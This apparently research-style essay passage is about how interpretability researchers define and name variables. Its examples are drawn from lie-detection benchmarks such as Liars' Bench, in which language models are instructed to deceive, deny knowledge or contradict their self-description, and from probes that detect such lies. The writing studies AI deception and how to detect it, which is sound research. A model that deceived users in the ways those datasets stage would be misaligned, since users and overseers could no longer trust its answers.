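The essay *Your Causal Variables Are Irreducibly Subjective* argues that this choice of names requires judgment that no formal method can replace. Causal analysis starts from well-defined variables and doesn't supply them. For example, "helpfulness" and "answering the user's request without increasing the provider's legal liability" are different variables, and an experiment on one doesn't show what an experiment on the other would have found.

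A reader of the essay asked whether unsupervised learning, in which an algorithm finds patterns without labels, would be more objective. The author replied that it only moves the choice, because someone still has to select the data and the kind of structure to look for, then judge whether the results look right.

The essay's remedy is for researchers to describe each variable in ordinary language, have a language model use the description to label examples, check a sample of the labels by hand, and publish the whole procedure. Anyone can then examine the examples and change a definition they disagree with.

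Lie detection shows why this is useful. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), one part of the Liars' Bench dataset counts a reply as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answers correctly. Other parts count a reply as a lie if the model denies knowing the answer to a question from a user with harmful intentions, or claims the opposite of its established description of itself. These are different variables, and a probe for one may fail on another. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports that models trained to lie for such tests may not hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about, and that some labels for replies to harmful requests are wrong.

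A claim about a variable can be objective once researchers have fixed the variable and its labelling procedure. They can then test whether a probe predicts the labels on new examples, and whether an intervention changes the output as the labels predict. People who disagree about the meaning of "lie" can still agree that a probe detects contradictions of the assistant's default answers with an AUROC of 0.976 on a given dataset.

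A reproducible label can still have a misleading name. For example, a team could publish a procedure that perfectly identifies which statements people commonly assert, but call the label "truth". Checking a hundred statements by hand wouldn't expose the mistake if the commonly asserted ones were all true and the rest were all false.

The choice of name is also less arbitrary than "irreducibly subjective" suggests. Researchers could label Othello discs by colour or by owner, but one labelling was much easier to read from the network's hidden states than the other. Different names also imply different predictions. A state that represents truth should respond to a correct multiplication that nobody has ever written down, whereas a state that represents what people commonly assert should not.
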